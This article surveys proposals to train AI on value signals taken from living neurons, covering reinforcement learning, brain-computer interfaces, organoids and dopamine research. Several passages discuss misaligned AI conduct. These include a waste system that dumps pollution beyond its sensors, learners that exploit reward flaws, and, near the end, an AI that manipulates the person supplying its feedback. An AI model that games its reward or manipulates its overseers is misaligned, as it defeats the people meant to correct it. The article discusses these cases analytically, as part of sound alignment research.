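# Living neural tissue as a source of value signals for training AI

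## Reward, value and the tissues that could supply them

A value signal is any signal that a learning system uses as a measure of how good or bad a state, an action or an outcome is. AI developers mostly get value signals from software or from people who compare a model's answers. A small research literature covers another source, living neurons. Researchers record the neurons' activity, convert it into a number, and use that number to train an artificial learner. The neurons can be in the reward circuit of a rat, in the brain of a person watching a machine at work or, so far mostly in proposals, in a culture in a dish.

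### Reinforcement learning with a thermostat

This section's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the terms with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The current temperature is the *state*. Turning the heater on or off is the *action*. The *reward* is the number the thermostat receives at each step, here 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each temperature. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training shifts the policy towards the actions that brought more reward, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and leaves it off when the room is warm.

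Reward at a single step is a poor guide to action. At 65°F, switching the heater on brings no immediate reward, because the room is still too cold one step later. Many methods therefore also estimate a *value function*, the total reward expected from a given state onward, with later rewards counting for less. Girdler, Caldbeck and Bae (2022), in *Neural Decoders Using Reinforcement Learning in Brain Machine Interfaces*, write this total as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its weight to about a third.

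Some learners divide the work in two. An *actor* holds the policy and chooses actions, and a *critic* estimates value and marks what the actor did. The mark is usually the *reward prediction error*, also known as the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's estimate for the old state and V(s′) is its estimate for the new one. Suppose the room is at 67°F, where the estimate is 5. The heater comes on, the room reaches 68°F, the reward is 1, and the estimate for 68°F is 6. With γ at 0.9, the error δ is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. The step went better than estimated, so training makes heating at 67°F more likely and raises the estimate for 67°F. Some dopamine neurons appear to signal a quantity much like δ, which is one reason people thought of connecting neurons to this scheme. A related quantity, the *advantage*, measures how much better an action is than the policy's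 average action in the same state.

This update works the same way whether the evaluation comes from a rule written by a programmer, as with the thermostat, or from living neurons recorded in a laboratory. A critic that takes its evaluations from living neurons is a *biological critic*.

### Where the reward comes from today

Nobody can write a simple numerical rule for what makes an answer helpful, so developers of language models use substitutes. An older one is the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. Lambert calls the result at best a proxy for the real objective. For tasks with checkable answers, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes verifiable rewards, where a program runs unit tests on code or compares a mathematical answer with the correct one, so the developer needs no reward model. An automatic grader can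 score open-ended work. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a language model scores a research report against a weighted list of criteria, and the system that writes these lists is rewarded when its list ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. Developers also combine these sources. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that Lambert uses as a standard recipe, combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-trained reward models for general requests. None of the recipes he describes uses a signal from neural tissue, and proposals for living value signals aim to fill that gap.

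### From an event to an update

Any scheme that uses tissue must link six components: an event, a response in the tissue, a recording, a decoder, a number, and an update to the learner. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) built five of the six at Tufts University, as described in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*.

The event was artificial. Volunteers watched a program land a simulated spacecraft, fly a bird between pipes or move a block with a simulated robot arm. At some random point in an episode the software switched the program from near-optimal actions to bad ones. (In other passive-watching experiments the event could just as well be a real robot dropping something.)

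In response, neurons in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, changed their activity, and blood flow there then changed. This was the only step that took place in living tissue.

The team used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) for the recording. A headband shines infrared light at two wavelengths into the head and measures what comes back, and a computer uses the difference to work out how much of the blood is carrying oxygen. The firing of neurons has to be inferred from this blood measurement.

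The decoder is a trained program that turns recorded neural activity into a label or a number. Here it took windows of roughly five to seven seconds, reduced each to a few statistics such as mean and slope, and passed them to a standard classifier. The classifier output 0 for optimal behaviour and 1 for suboptimal, and a finer version added 2 for the worst. The planned next step, the update, would use that number to train the program on the screen, but the published experiment did not include it.

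The decoder reintroduces a good deal of human design. A classifier needs labelled examples to learn from, and the labels in this experiment came from the software that had degraded the agent's behaviour, not from the volunteers. The decoder therefore learned which patterns of blood flow go with the experimenters' definition of a bad performance. If a volunteer thought a crooked landing was fine, the system would count a correct reading of that opinion as a mistake. Any decoder trained on outside labels has this problem to some degree, so the phrase "biological value signal" understates the role of human design.

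It also matters whether the tissue supplies the learner's state or its reward. In most brain-machine interfaces that use reinforcement learning, neurons supply the state. For example, electrodes in a monkey's motor cortex record activity related to a movement, and the learner translates that activity into the motion of a cursor. The experimenter's software, not the neurons, provides the reward. Girdler and colleagues single out a 2011 study by Mahmoudi and Sanchez because it took both inputs from one rat. The state came from the motor cortex, and the reward came from the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain whose activity changes with expected reward.

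### The tissues and the instruments

Researchers can use three kinds of tissue. An intact human brain can respond to almost anything the person can watch and understand, but for most people researchers have to record from outside the skull. In an animal's reward circuit, they can record directly from the cells of interest, but this requires surgery, and fewer events mean anything to the animal.

The remaining option is tissue grown from cells, either as a flat culture or as a brain organoid, a small three-dimensional tissue that resembles part of the brain. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), the founding programme of a research community centred on Johns Hopkins University, describes standardised brain organoids that are under half a millimetre across, contain fewer than 100,000 cells and are about one three-millionth the size of a human brain. Other groups have grown them to three to five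 millimetres and kept them alive for more than a year. Most fire spontaneously and react to electrical stimulation. They have no body or upbringing, so it is far from obvious what would count as good or bad for them.

Each tissue comes with its own instruments.

| Method | Tissue | What it measures | Speed | Spatial detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Animals, some patients | Voltage inside the brain | Milliseconds | Down to a single neuron |
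| Electrode array | Flat cultures, organoids | Voltage from cells near each electrode | Milliseconds | Depends on the number and spacing of electrodes |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | People | Voltage on the scalp | About 1 millisecond | Centimetres; an average over tens of millions of neurons |
| fNIRS | People | Blood oxygen, by light | About 10 readings a second, but the response lags by 5–7 seconds | Coarse, and only the outer brain |
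| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | People | Blood oxygen, by magnetism | About one reading every 2 seconds; the response peaks after 3–6 seconds | About 1 millimetre, across the whole brain |

Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, give the reach of implants and the delay of fMRI. *A Review of Brain Activity and EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces for Rehabilitation Application* gives the timing of EEG, and *Bio-robotics research for non-invasive myoelectric neural interfaces for upper-limb prosthetic control* gives the number of neurons under each scalp electrode. For the blood-based methods, *A conceptual space for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* gives the sampling rates, Santaniello and colleagues give the fNIRS lag, and *Identifying Thematics in a Brain-Computer Interface Research* gives the spatial detail of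 fMRI. Jain and colleagues rate the spatial resolution of fNIRS as low, the same as EEG, but Santaniello and colleagues chose fNIRS partly because they consider its spatial resolution better than that of EEG.

Sampling faster with fNIRS or fMRI does not help much, because blood oxygen changes slowly. A program playing a video game may take dozens of actions before the oxygen level reflects any one of them. EEG avoids this delay. When a person sees or makes a mistake, the scalp voltage changes briefly within half a second of the wrong action. Jain and colleagues note that this change, called an *error-related potential*, is large enough to detect without averaging over many events.

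Depth also limits what wearable sensors can measure. Infrared light penetrates only a few centimetres, so fNIRS cannot reach the nucleus accumbens, and EEG blurs the activity beneath each electrode. Recording from the reward circuit itself requires an implant or a non-portable scanner. As a result, animal experiments and wearable human ones tend to measure different things. An electrode in a rat's accumbens sits among cells that respond to expected reward, whereas a headband or scalp cap picks up activity that accompanies noticing that something has gone wrong.

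### Live tissue, recorded data and brain-inspired code

People use phrases like "brain-based reward" for arrangements that have little in common.

With *live tissue in the loop*, neurons respond to what the learner has just done, and their response changes the learner during the session. In one human case, described by Girdler and colleagues, a person with a chronic spinal cord injury used brain signals to control an electrical stimulator that opened and closed the hand. The actor chose the movement from the person's EEG. The critic checked the same EEG for error-related potentials and sent the actor a right-or-wrong signal. Over four sessions, both performed at around 65%.

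With *recorded brain data*, the laboratory collects the signals first and trains a system on them afterwards. The Tufts dataset is an example. Recordings are easy to reuse, and researchers can run the same hour of neural activity through fifty versions of an algorithm. But the tissue is never exposed to what the trained system goes on to do, so if a learner behaves in a new way, the recording contains no reaction to it and the decoder can only extrapolate.

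*Brain-inspired code* is an algorithm modelled on how brains learn, and it contains no tissue. One example is attention-gated reinforcement learning, which Roelfsema and van Ooyen published in 2005. It adjusts a neural network using a global error signal, which reflects changes in expected reward, and a feedback signal modelled on attention. These categories can overlap in a single experiment, which causes much of the confusion. Girdler and colleagues describe a study that applied this algorithm to recordings from the motor cortex of a macaque moving a cursor with a joystick. The learning rule was brain-inspired and the input was recorded brain data, but the reward came from a formula based on how far the cursor had moved between time steps.

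Researchers have run experiments in animals and people, but these are small. The table in Girdler and colleagues covers 24 studies of reinforcement learning in brain-machine interfaces. Only eight include a closed-loop test, in which neural signals control the device as they arrive, and one of those eight used simulated neurons for it. The studies typically have one or two subjects, and the largest has 20. Most set the reward in software. The review excluded papers that only model reward, so its count understates the interest in reading reward from the brain, but few of the studies it covers passed such a reading to a learner. Santaniello and colleagues cite three studies between 2020 and 2023 that fed error-related potentials into the training of artificial agents and report that the agents learned more efficiently. Their own loop, which would use fNIRS, is still at the planning stage.

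Work on organoids is less advanced. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* largely describes future work, and in February 2023 it reported no known relevant study that had used a brain organoid as a learning system. The closest experiment was by Kagan and colleagues, in which a flat culture of cortical neurons changed its activity to play a simulated game. The tissue did the learning, and a computer supplied the feedback. Nobody appears to have trained a large general-purpose model on values taken from live tissue of any kind.

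## The case for grounding an AI's values in living reward circuits

Asking someone which of two answers is better takes a few seconds. Reading a value signal from neurons takes a laboratory and sometimes a surgeon, so anyone who prefers the neurons needs a reason. The usual one is an argument with four premises:

1. Human values are hard to specify, either as a formula or through people's choices.
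2. Human values arise from reward systems in the brain.
3. Instruments can read those reward systems.
4. A learner trained on the readings will acquire the values, or at least something closer to them than stated preferences would give it.

Few authors defend all four. Several care mainly about the link between values and reward systems because they hope to learn from the brain how to write a better reward function, and they don't plan to use living neurons.

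### Specifying what people value

*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) describes an autonomous waste system with the goal "reduce pollution". The system dumps its waste in a neighbouring region, out of range of its own sensors, and the measured pollution falls. The person who set the goal also cared about the neighbours but did not think to say so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Quanta Magazine, thinks a highly competent machine combined with people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly is enough to cause catastrophe.

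One way round this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's behaviour a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. But many different values can produce the same behaviour, a problem that *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) takes as its starting point. A man who gives up his seat on a bus may care about the passenger who needs it, want to impress a friend, or be getting off at the next stop. Measuring his brain could in principle distinguish these reasons, which is probably the main advantage of grounding an AI's values in reward circuits.

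Lambert warns that training on stated preferences relies on assumptions about its tools that often fail in practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges one that most current methods share, namely that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences.

The criticism that no single number captures what people care about applies to biological critics too, because a learner that uses a value decoded from the nucleus accumbens is still maximising a single number. Neuroscience is also not the only option when behaviour is ambiguous. *Machine Theory of Mind* proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. If the man on the bus values his elderly mother's comfort, he probably also values the elderly passenger's comfort.

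A capable model might also understand human values and still not pursue them, in which case a better description of those values would not fix the problem. Defenders of value signals can reasonably reply that a training signal changes what the learner does as well as informing it. The fourth premise concerns whether the signal changes the learner in the right way.

### From reward circuits to values

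Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) that affective neuroscience, the study of emotions and the brain circuits behind them, could supply foundations for describing human values. Their later paper with Adam Safron divides human values into three parts. The first is the set of internal reward systems that all mammals share, such as play, fear, rage, lust, care, seeking, and panic or grief. The second is how humans have elaborated on these, through family membership, group affiliation, storytelling and gift giving. The third comes from people thinking about their values over several thousand years of social and cultural history.

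Sarma and colleagues call this one possible division and do not claim that all of it sits in reward circuits. They think people probably inherit the last part through culture. The belief that judges should not hear cases about their own relatives is an example, and it is hard to see which mammalian circuit would contain it.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more detailed account of how such a value could grow out of simple circuits, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone sets out in *Asterisk*. Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts life knowing very little and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends out the rewards and other signals that train the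 learning subsystem, and evolution fixed most of its rules. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), includes Byrnes's rough estimate that about 96% of the brain learns from scratch.

A researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires may feel ashamed. The unpleasant signal comes largely from her steering subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist or of admiration. To explain the reaction, Byrnes proposes a set of circuits that he calls *Thought Assessors*. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and is trained to predict one thing that the steering subsystem is about to do. Connections that help the prediction survive, and the others weaken. Over years, the assessor comes to respond to learned concepts that tend to precede the innate reaction.

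Laughter is his best-developed example. On this theory, a baby's steering subsystem triggers laughter when it detects mild signs of danger but no serious threat, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor learns which situations precede the laugh. As the child's model of the world grows, they come to include social awkwardness and jokes.

Some evidence fits the account. Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect to find evolution's custom rules. He also cites young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it. During practice, their dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory, so the reward clearly depends on something the bird has learned. None of this shows that Thought Assessors exist, and Marblestone says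 that neither their biology nor their algorithm is fully worked out.

If Byrnes is right, recording only the innate signals would miss most of what people mean by values. Wanting the respect of one's colleagues, for example, takes an innate social drive, a learned predictor, and an upbringing that leads to having colleagues. The nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, which Byrnes puts in the learning subsystem, so an electrode there would pick up evaluations that depend on the animal's history. Two rats with different lives could then give a learner different rewards for the same action. This might be useful to someone who wants values shaped by experience, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to find values that all humans share.

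*Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, a forum post about a theory of human values, describes what looks like one very complicated set of values as a series of bargains among many fairly simple circuits, each with a different goal. The reward system helped form the circuits, on this view, but the values lie in the bargains. If so, a probe on the reward system would record a cause of the values but not the values themselves.

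### Would a life rich in reward be a good life?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin has asked most directly whether human reward functions are worth aligning an AI to. *AI alignment and human reward* (Butlin, 2021) starts from the fact that people value things in several ways. They have various kinds of desires and preferences and, if they engage in reinforcement learning, reward functions too. An AI meant to learn "what humans value" could learn any of these.

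Butlin defines a person's reward function as the innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social interactions have positive values, while injury and illness have negative ones. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friendships, so these are not part of the function. The reward function is fundamental in the sense that a person learns all their other values on the basis of it.

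He then proposes that a set of values is a good target for alignment only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He applies this test using a list of goods that philosophers often defend: pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement, and excellence in work and play.

High-reward lives would contain more of the goods on this list than one might expect. They would include plenty of food and little physical suffering, and real friends and family if the social rewards require them. Knowledge and achievement are the goods most likely to be missing. But psychologists argue that people are intrinsically motivated to explore and learn, and some researchers explain part of this motivation by supposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. A high-reward life may therefore include knowledge too.

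Butlin also has reasons for pessimism, starting with the question of where the agent ends and its environment begins. In standard reinforcement learning, reward comes from outside the agent. An organism generates its own reward signals from what it perceives, so the "agent" in the theory looks like a small part of the mind that receives signals from the rest. Direct brain stimulation would make an excellent life for that small part, but most people would not want it, and many philosophers judge that a life of simulated experience is not a good one. The relation between pleasure and reward is also uncertain, as discussed in the next section. Finally, people seem to learn values through several systems at once. If those systems use different reward functions, there is no single human reward function for an instrument to read.

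This problem is especially serious for biological critics. A programmer who writes a reward function can at least try to reward real friendship and ignore an imitation of it. But a recording of the brain's reward signal includes the signal whether real friendship or an imitation produced it.

### Reading the reward systems

Optimism about reading the brain has grown as decoders have improved. Mineault and colleagues compare how fast brain-computer interfaces transmit information. Implanted electrodes have decoded speech at about 13 bits per second, and fMRI has decoded text at about 7. fNIRS, the method in the Tufts experiment, reached 0.078 bits per second in a task with three possible answers. At that rate, a single yes-or-no judgement takes about 13 seconds.

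Neural data should be judged against behaviour, the cheaper alternative. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and one estimate puts the limit for a wide range of visible behaviour at about 10. Mineault and colleagues conclude that neural data is worth collecting at scale if people cannot express the information through behaviour, or if the brain supplies it at a lower cost per bit. They consider the second condition a high bar.

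These figures come from people spelling, speaking or looking at pictures, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone can read values from the brain. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the case for values specifically, and proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on human brain data. Valuation engages a network of brain regions, including the amygdala, which helps mark what is important, and the insula, which monitors the body's internal state. Some of this activity is automatic, so according to the paper it should give a more immediate and objective signal than a preference rating.

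Calling a neural response "objective" should probably mean only that the person did not choose it. An automatic reaction can still be prejudiced or badly informed, and stated judgements sometimes improve on it. For example, if a juror dislikes the defendant's face but votes on the evidence anyway, the vote is a better signal of value than the juror's neural response.

Reading the reward itself is harder than reading a reaction. Mineault and colleagues suggest recovering it from the reward prediction error, which some dopamine neurons appear to signal. The equation for that error rearranges to:

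r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

We can recover the reward in the previous section's thermostat example from an error of 1.4, a discount factor of 0.9 and value estimates of 6 and 5, since 1.4 − 5.4 + 5 = 1. Researchers can read the thermostat's estimates from its memory, but in a brain they would have to infer V as well. The signals also differ between neurons, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. Even with good data, several reward functions may fit equally well.

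The brain's rewards also differ from the ones in textbooks. They have several components, such as hunger, thirst, sleep and parental care, and they change over a lifetime. Many are *homeostatic*, meaning they shrink as the animal gets what it needs. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty person but barely rewarding after three glasses. So the premise that instruments can read the reward systems is true only in a weak sense, because they can detect some correlates of evaluation in some regions, which is far less than detecting what a person values.

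### What the learner would acquire

Suppose the readings were good. The argument still needs a learner to pick up the values behind them.

*Neuroscience and Alignment*, a forum post, gives the most optimistic reason to expect this. Its reasoning is that the human brain is a working example of a value-aligned system and runs on the same basic principles as artificial networks, so researchers should decode human values, or whatever generates them, directly from the brain. The hope is that these generators are separable from the rest of the brain. If they are not, according to the post, other methods will also fail, because a model trained on human preferences simulates less than a whole brain and so must leave out something necessary.

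This last step seems too quick. A model might learn a usable approximation of human morality from a lot of human writing without running the computation that produced the writing. A commenter on the post raised a stronger objection, that moral reasoning in the brain is aligned in the way a puddle is aligned with its hole. Social pressure and biological limits, such as people's inability to double the size of their own brains, hold it in shape. The same reasoning may take another shape in a mind hundreds of times larger. The reply was that most people would still have the drive not to kill their friends and family, and that finding out what determines a person's values is a technical problem. That may be true, but the problem is much larger than decoding a signal.

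Training gives another reason for doubt. A reward adjusts the learner's parameters, but does not guarantee that the learner will come to care about the reward or about whatever it was tracking. People are evidence of this. A mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, although the feeling is presumably rewarding, because she wants the proof itself. Her reward system, her other learning mechanisms and her education produced that desire together, and a learner that received only the reward signal would lack the other influences.

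Byrnes describes a dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. If the reward keeps reshaping the learner's desires for a long time, the learner tends to exploit every flaw in the reward's design. If the reward shapes them less, the desires depend heavily on the order of the learner's experiences and on how it extends its concepts to new situations. A reward from living tissue is exposed to both problems.

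People with healthy reward circuits can also behave badly. Mineault and colleagues admit that humans wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these faults along with the virtues. Copying an admirable person does not solve this, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. Mineault and colleagues propose copying selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and leaving out the rest.

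Direct evidence for this premise is thin. Mineault and colleagues describe speech models that researchers fine-tuned on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The models improved on tasks that require understanding meaning, across three model families, which shows that brain data can teach a model about language. But when another group fine-tuned language models on fMRI data from people making moral decisions, it found no benefit, though the data may have been too scarce. As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues had seen no clear demonstration that fine-tuning on brain data helps in a way directly relevant to safety.

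The more modest claim, that brain data would bring a learner *closer* to human values than stated preferences do, is therefore still open. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), also by Sarma, Hay and Safron, proposes a sensible version of it. The AI would start with a guess about what people value, based on neuropsychology, and refine it by watching them. With a better first guess, the AI could need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes. This works only if the findings behind the guess are right, and the three authors are worried enough about unreliable results in psychology and biology to call for a replication effort first.

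### What people find rewarding and what is good

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could still fail, because the premises describe what brains reward and not what an AI ought to promote. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper, separates the technical part of the alignment problem from the normative part, which asks what values, if any, we ought to encode. Google DeepMind (2020) likewise concluded that technical work alone cannot settle which values to choose, so better electrodes would not be enough.

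Defenders can fairly answer that preference ratings have the same gap, since what someone prefers may also be bad. But the gap is wider for reward circuits, because evolution shaped them for survival and reproduction. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad apply to AI a family of arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. Someone who accepts such arguments has a reason to trust innate rewards less than other evidence.

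The usual way to close the gap is to screen the reward functions. Mineault and colleagues hope to identify human reward functions, implement the useful ones, and discard whatever leads to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. They add that the right values for an AI may differ from human ones anyway. Screening is reasonable, but it needs a standard other than the reward function being inspected. In practice, that standard would come from people's considered judgements, meaning their stated preferences and the deliberated culture that Sarma and colleagues put in the last part of their division. But the case for using reward circuits starts from the premise that these sources are too unreliable to train on.

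### Live tissue or knowledge of the brain

Most of these proposals would not put a living neuron in the training loop.

| Proposal | What it takes from the brain | Live tissue during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues | A starting description of human values, and simulations of simple nervous systems | No |
| Butlin | A possible target for what an AI should learn | Not required |
| Byrnes, as described in Asterisk | The design of innate drives, as a model for written reward functions | No |
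| Mineault and colleagues, on reward functions | The form of human rewards, after screening | No |
| Mineault and colleagues, on fine-tuning | Recorded brain activity | No |
| *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* | Neural signals of valuation | Recordings could supply them |
| *Neuroscience and Alignment* | The mechanisms that generate values | No |
| A brain-computer interface or organoid connected to a model | Continuing responses to what the model does | Yes |

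The idea in the last row is mostly discussed informally. People ask whether an interface or a lab-grown organoid could let a model take its values directly from neurons, but they rarely say which signals the model should follow or why.

One clear advantage of live tissue over the alternatives is that it can respond to events nobody foresaw. If a household robot stacked clean plates on a sleeping cat, a person watching would react at once, whereas a written reward function would need a term for cats. Mineault and colleagues list other cases where neural data might carry information that people struggle to put into words, including moral judgements, social intuition and the automatic responses that prevent a car accident. They are referring to recordings, but the point applies at least as well to a live signal.

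However, a live signal is hard to edit. A recording from a rat's nucleus accumbens mixes hunger, fear and curiosity in whatever proportion the rat feels them. This makes it harder to remove a reward for dominance than it would be in a reward function that the designer understands.

A homeostatic reward signal can mislead an AI if it comes from an animal. Mineault and colleagues point out that an AI with homeostatic drives would get less and less reward from turning the world into paperclips, so it would have a reason to stop. This works if the drive is the AI's own. An animal's reward signal falls when the animal has had enough, so an AI trained on a rat's signal could receive less reward for a good action because the rat had just eaten.

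Connecting tissue to a machine also loses a feature of the reward system that Byrnes considers central. In *Reward Function Design* he calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world, and he argues that human rewards are not like this. A person can feel ashamed at the mere thought of stealing, because her Thought Assessors respond to her own thoughts. They have no access to a robot's thoughts, so when she watches a robot, her brain can respond only to what the robot lets her see. The robot therefore receives a behaviorist reward, even though the signal comes from a human brain, and that reward does not penalize the robot for a theft she never notices.

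A learner could also raise its reward by manipulating the person. Byrnes describes this problem for any AI whose reward includes human feedback. A neural link makes it worse because the training signal also carries moment-by-moment information about what the person's brain responds to. Unlike a written reward function, the link would give a system whose values are still in doubt detailed information about how to please, frighten or distract the person whose reactions are supposed to correct it.

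## What reward neurons signal, compared with reinforcement learning algorithms

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to alter the activity and connections of others. Proposals to train machines on living value signals rest partly on the finding that some of these neurons appear to signal the reward prediction error. Experimenters have reproduced this result many times, but its interpretation is less settled. This matters because a machine trained on these neurons will learn from whatever signal they carry, whether or not it matches the textbook definition of reward prediction error.

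### A light and a drop of juice

Suppose a thirsty monkey sees a light and, one step later, gets a drop of juice, which counts as a reward of 1. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the value of the state before it stays close to 0. The error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), with γ = 0.9, as in the thermostat example. The monkey hasn't yet learned that juice follows the light, so V(light) starts at 0.

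When the light comes on in the first trial, there is no juice yet and V(light) is still 0, so δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. When the juice arrives and the trial ends, δ is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. The learner then raises V(light) by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is one half, V(light) is 0.5 after the first trial, 0.75 after the second and above 0.99 after the seventh. As V(light) grows, the error when the juice arrives shrinks.

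| | Light comes on | Juice arrives | Juice fails to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ before learning | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| δ after learning | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |

After learning, the prediction error δ is zero when the juice arrives, even though the monkey gets as much juice as before, because δ measures changes in expected reward. An experimenter who used δ to measure how good the juice is would wrongly conclude that the monkey no longer liked it.

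### The match with dopamine neurons

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the firing of many dopamine neurons in macaques matches the numbers in this table. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) puts the share at 55 to 80% of the neurons in those experiments. These cells fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, fired at their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

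Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning, using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, it learns very little about a second cue added to the tone, because the food is no surprise. Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons artificially, and the rats then did learn about the added cue. Other groups inhibited dopamine neurons and produced the effect of a negative error. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports that dopamine activity also creates representations of value in the neurons downstream.

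According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the match is clearest in the neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a small region of the midbrain, to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (Guan, Verch and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified account in which the firing of accumbens neurons encodes predicted value (V) and influences the VTA, which also receives signals about actual rewards, such as sugar on the tongue. The VTA compares the two and sends the error (δ) back to the accumbens as dopamine. On this account, an electrode that records the firing of accumbens neurons picks up something like V, while a dopamine sensor in the same place picks up something like δ, and a machine would learn very different things from the two signals.

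Dopamine does not always behave as the simple theory predicts. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the theory predicts no error. One possible explanation is that value rises more and more steeply near the goal, so each step produces a small positive error. Other researchers think the ramp reflects value or motivation. Dudhabhate and Costa note that dopamine mostly fits the simple model in tasks that a simple model can solve, and departs from it when animals do more complicated things.

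### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In textbook reinforcement learning, the value V is a single number, the average of the possible future rewards. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that the brain holds many predictions of reward at once, some high and some low, as newer distributional algorithms do.

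A small change to the learning rule produces optimistic and pessimistic predictors. Each predictor has one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones. For example, a cue might lead to either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal chance. A predictor with equal rates settles at 5. A predictor that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles at 7.5, where its bad surprises are three times as large as its good ones. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. If 5 drops then arrive, the optimistic predictor has an error of −2.5 and the pessimistic one an error of +2.5.

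Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in existing recordings from the VTA of mice. On each trial, six mice received one of seven volumes of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the volume was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. The volume at which a cell switched from negative to positive responses in half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half (a correlation of 0.58), which noise alone would not produce. In a separate task, five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% odour significantly optimistically and 9 significantly pessimistically, where chance would give about 3. The researchers could reconstruct the rough shape of the distribution of rewards the mice had experienced from each cell's switching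 point and the steepness of its responses.

Most of the mice contributed too few cells to analyse alone, and most cells came from different sessions. But the mouse with the most cells showed the same split: for the same drop of water, 6 of its 16 neurons responded above baseline and 5 below. Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, found similar diversity in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, so the pattern is probably not limited to one dataset.

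A biological critic's output would depend on which neurons it recorded. An electrode beside an optimistic cell and another beside a pessimistic one could give opposite signals for the same event. Averaging over many cells gives a steadier signal but discards the information about risk. The output would also depend on timing. Dabney and colleagues used only the period from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the reward, because the cells' initial response was positive for every reward volume. A decoder that used the first 200 milliseconds would score every outcome as positive.

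Neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed reward. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled an agent as a set of small learners, each with its own discount factor γ. Each learner discounts delayed reward exponentially, but together they discount it hyperbolically. For example, if the values of γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t). The agent's preference between two rewards can then reverse as they get closer. It prefers a reward of 2 after 14 steps (worth 0.133) to a reward of 1 after 11 steps (worth 0.083), but ten steps later it prefers the smaller reward (0.5 to 0.4). An agent with a single γ never reverses its preference in this way.

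In 2025, Masset and colleagues reported in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* that individual dopamine neurons in mice have different discount rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, a modeling paper from the same year, attributes differences in dopamine signals between parts of the striatum to how quickly stored values decay. If either is right, the discount factor (γ) reflected in a dopamine signal depends on where the sensor is placed.

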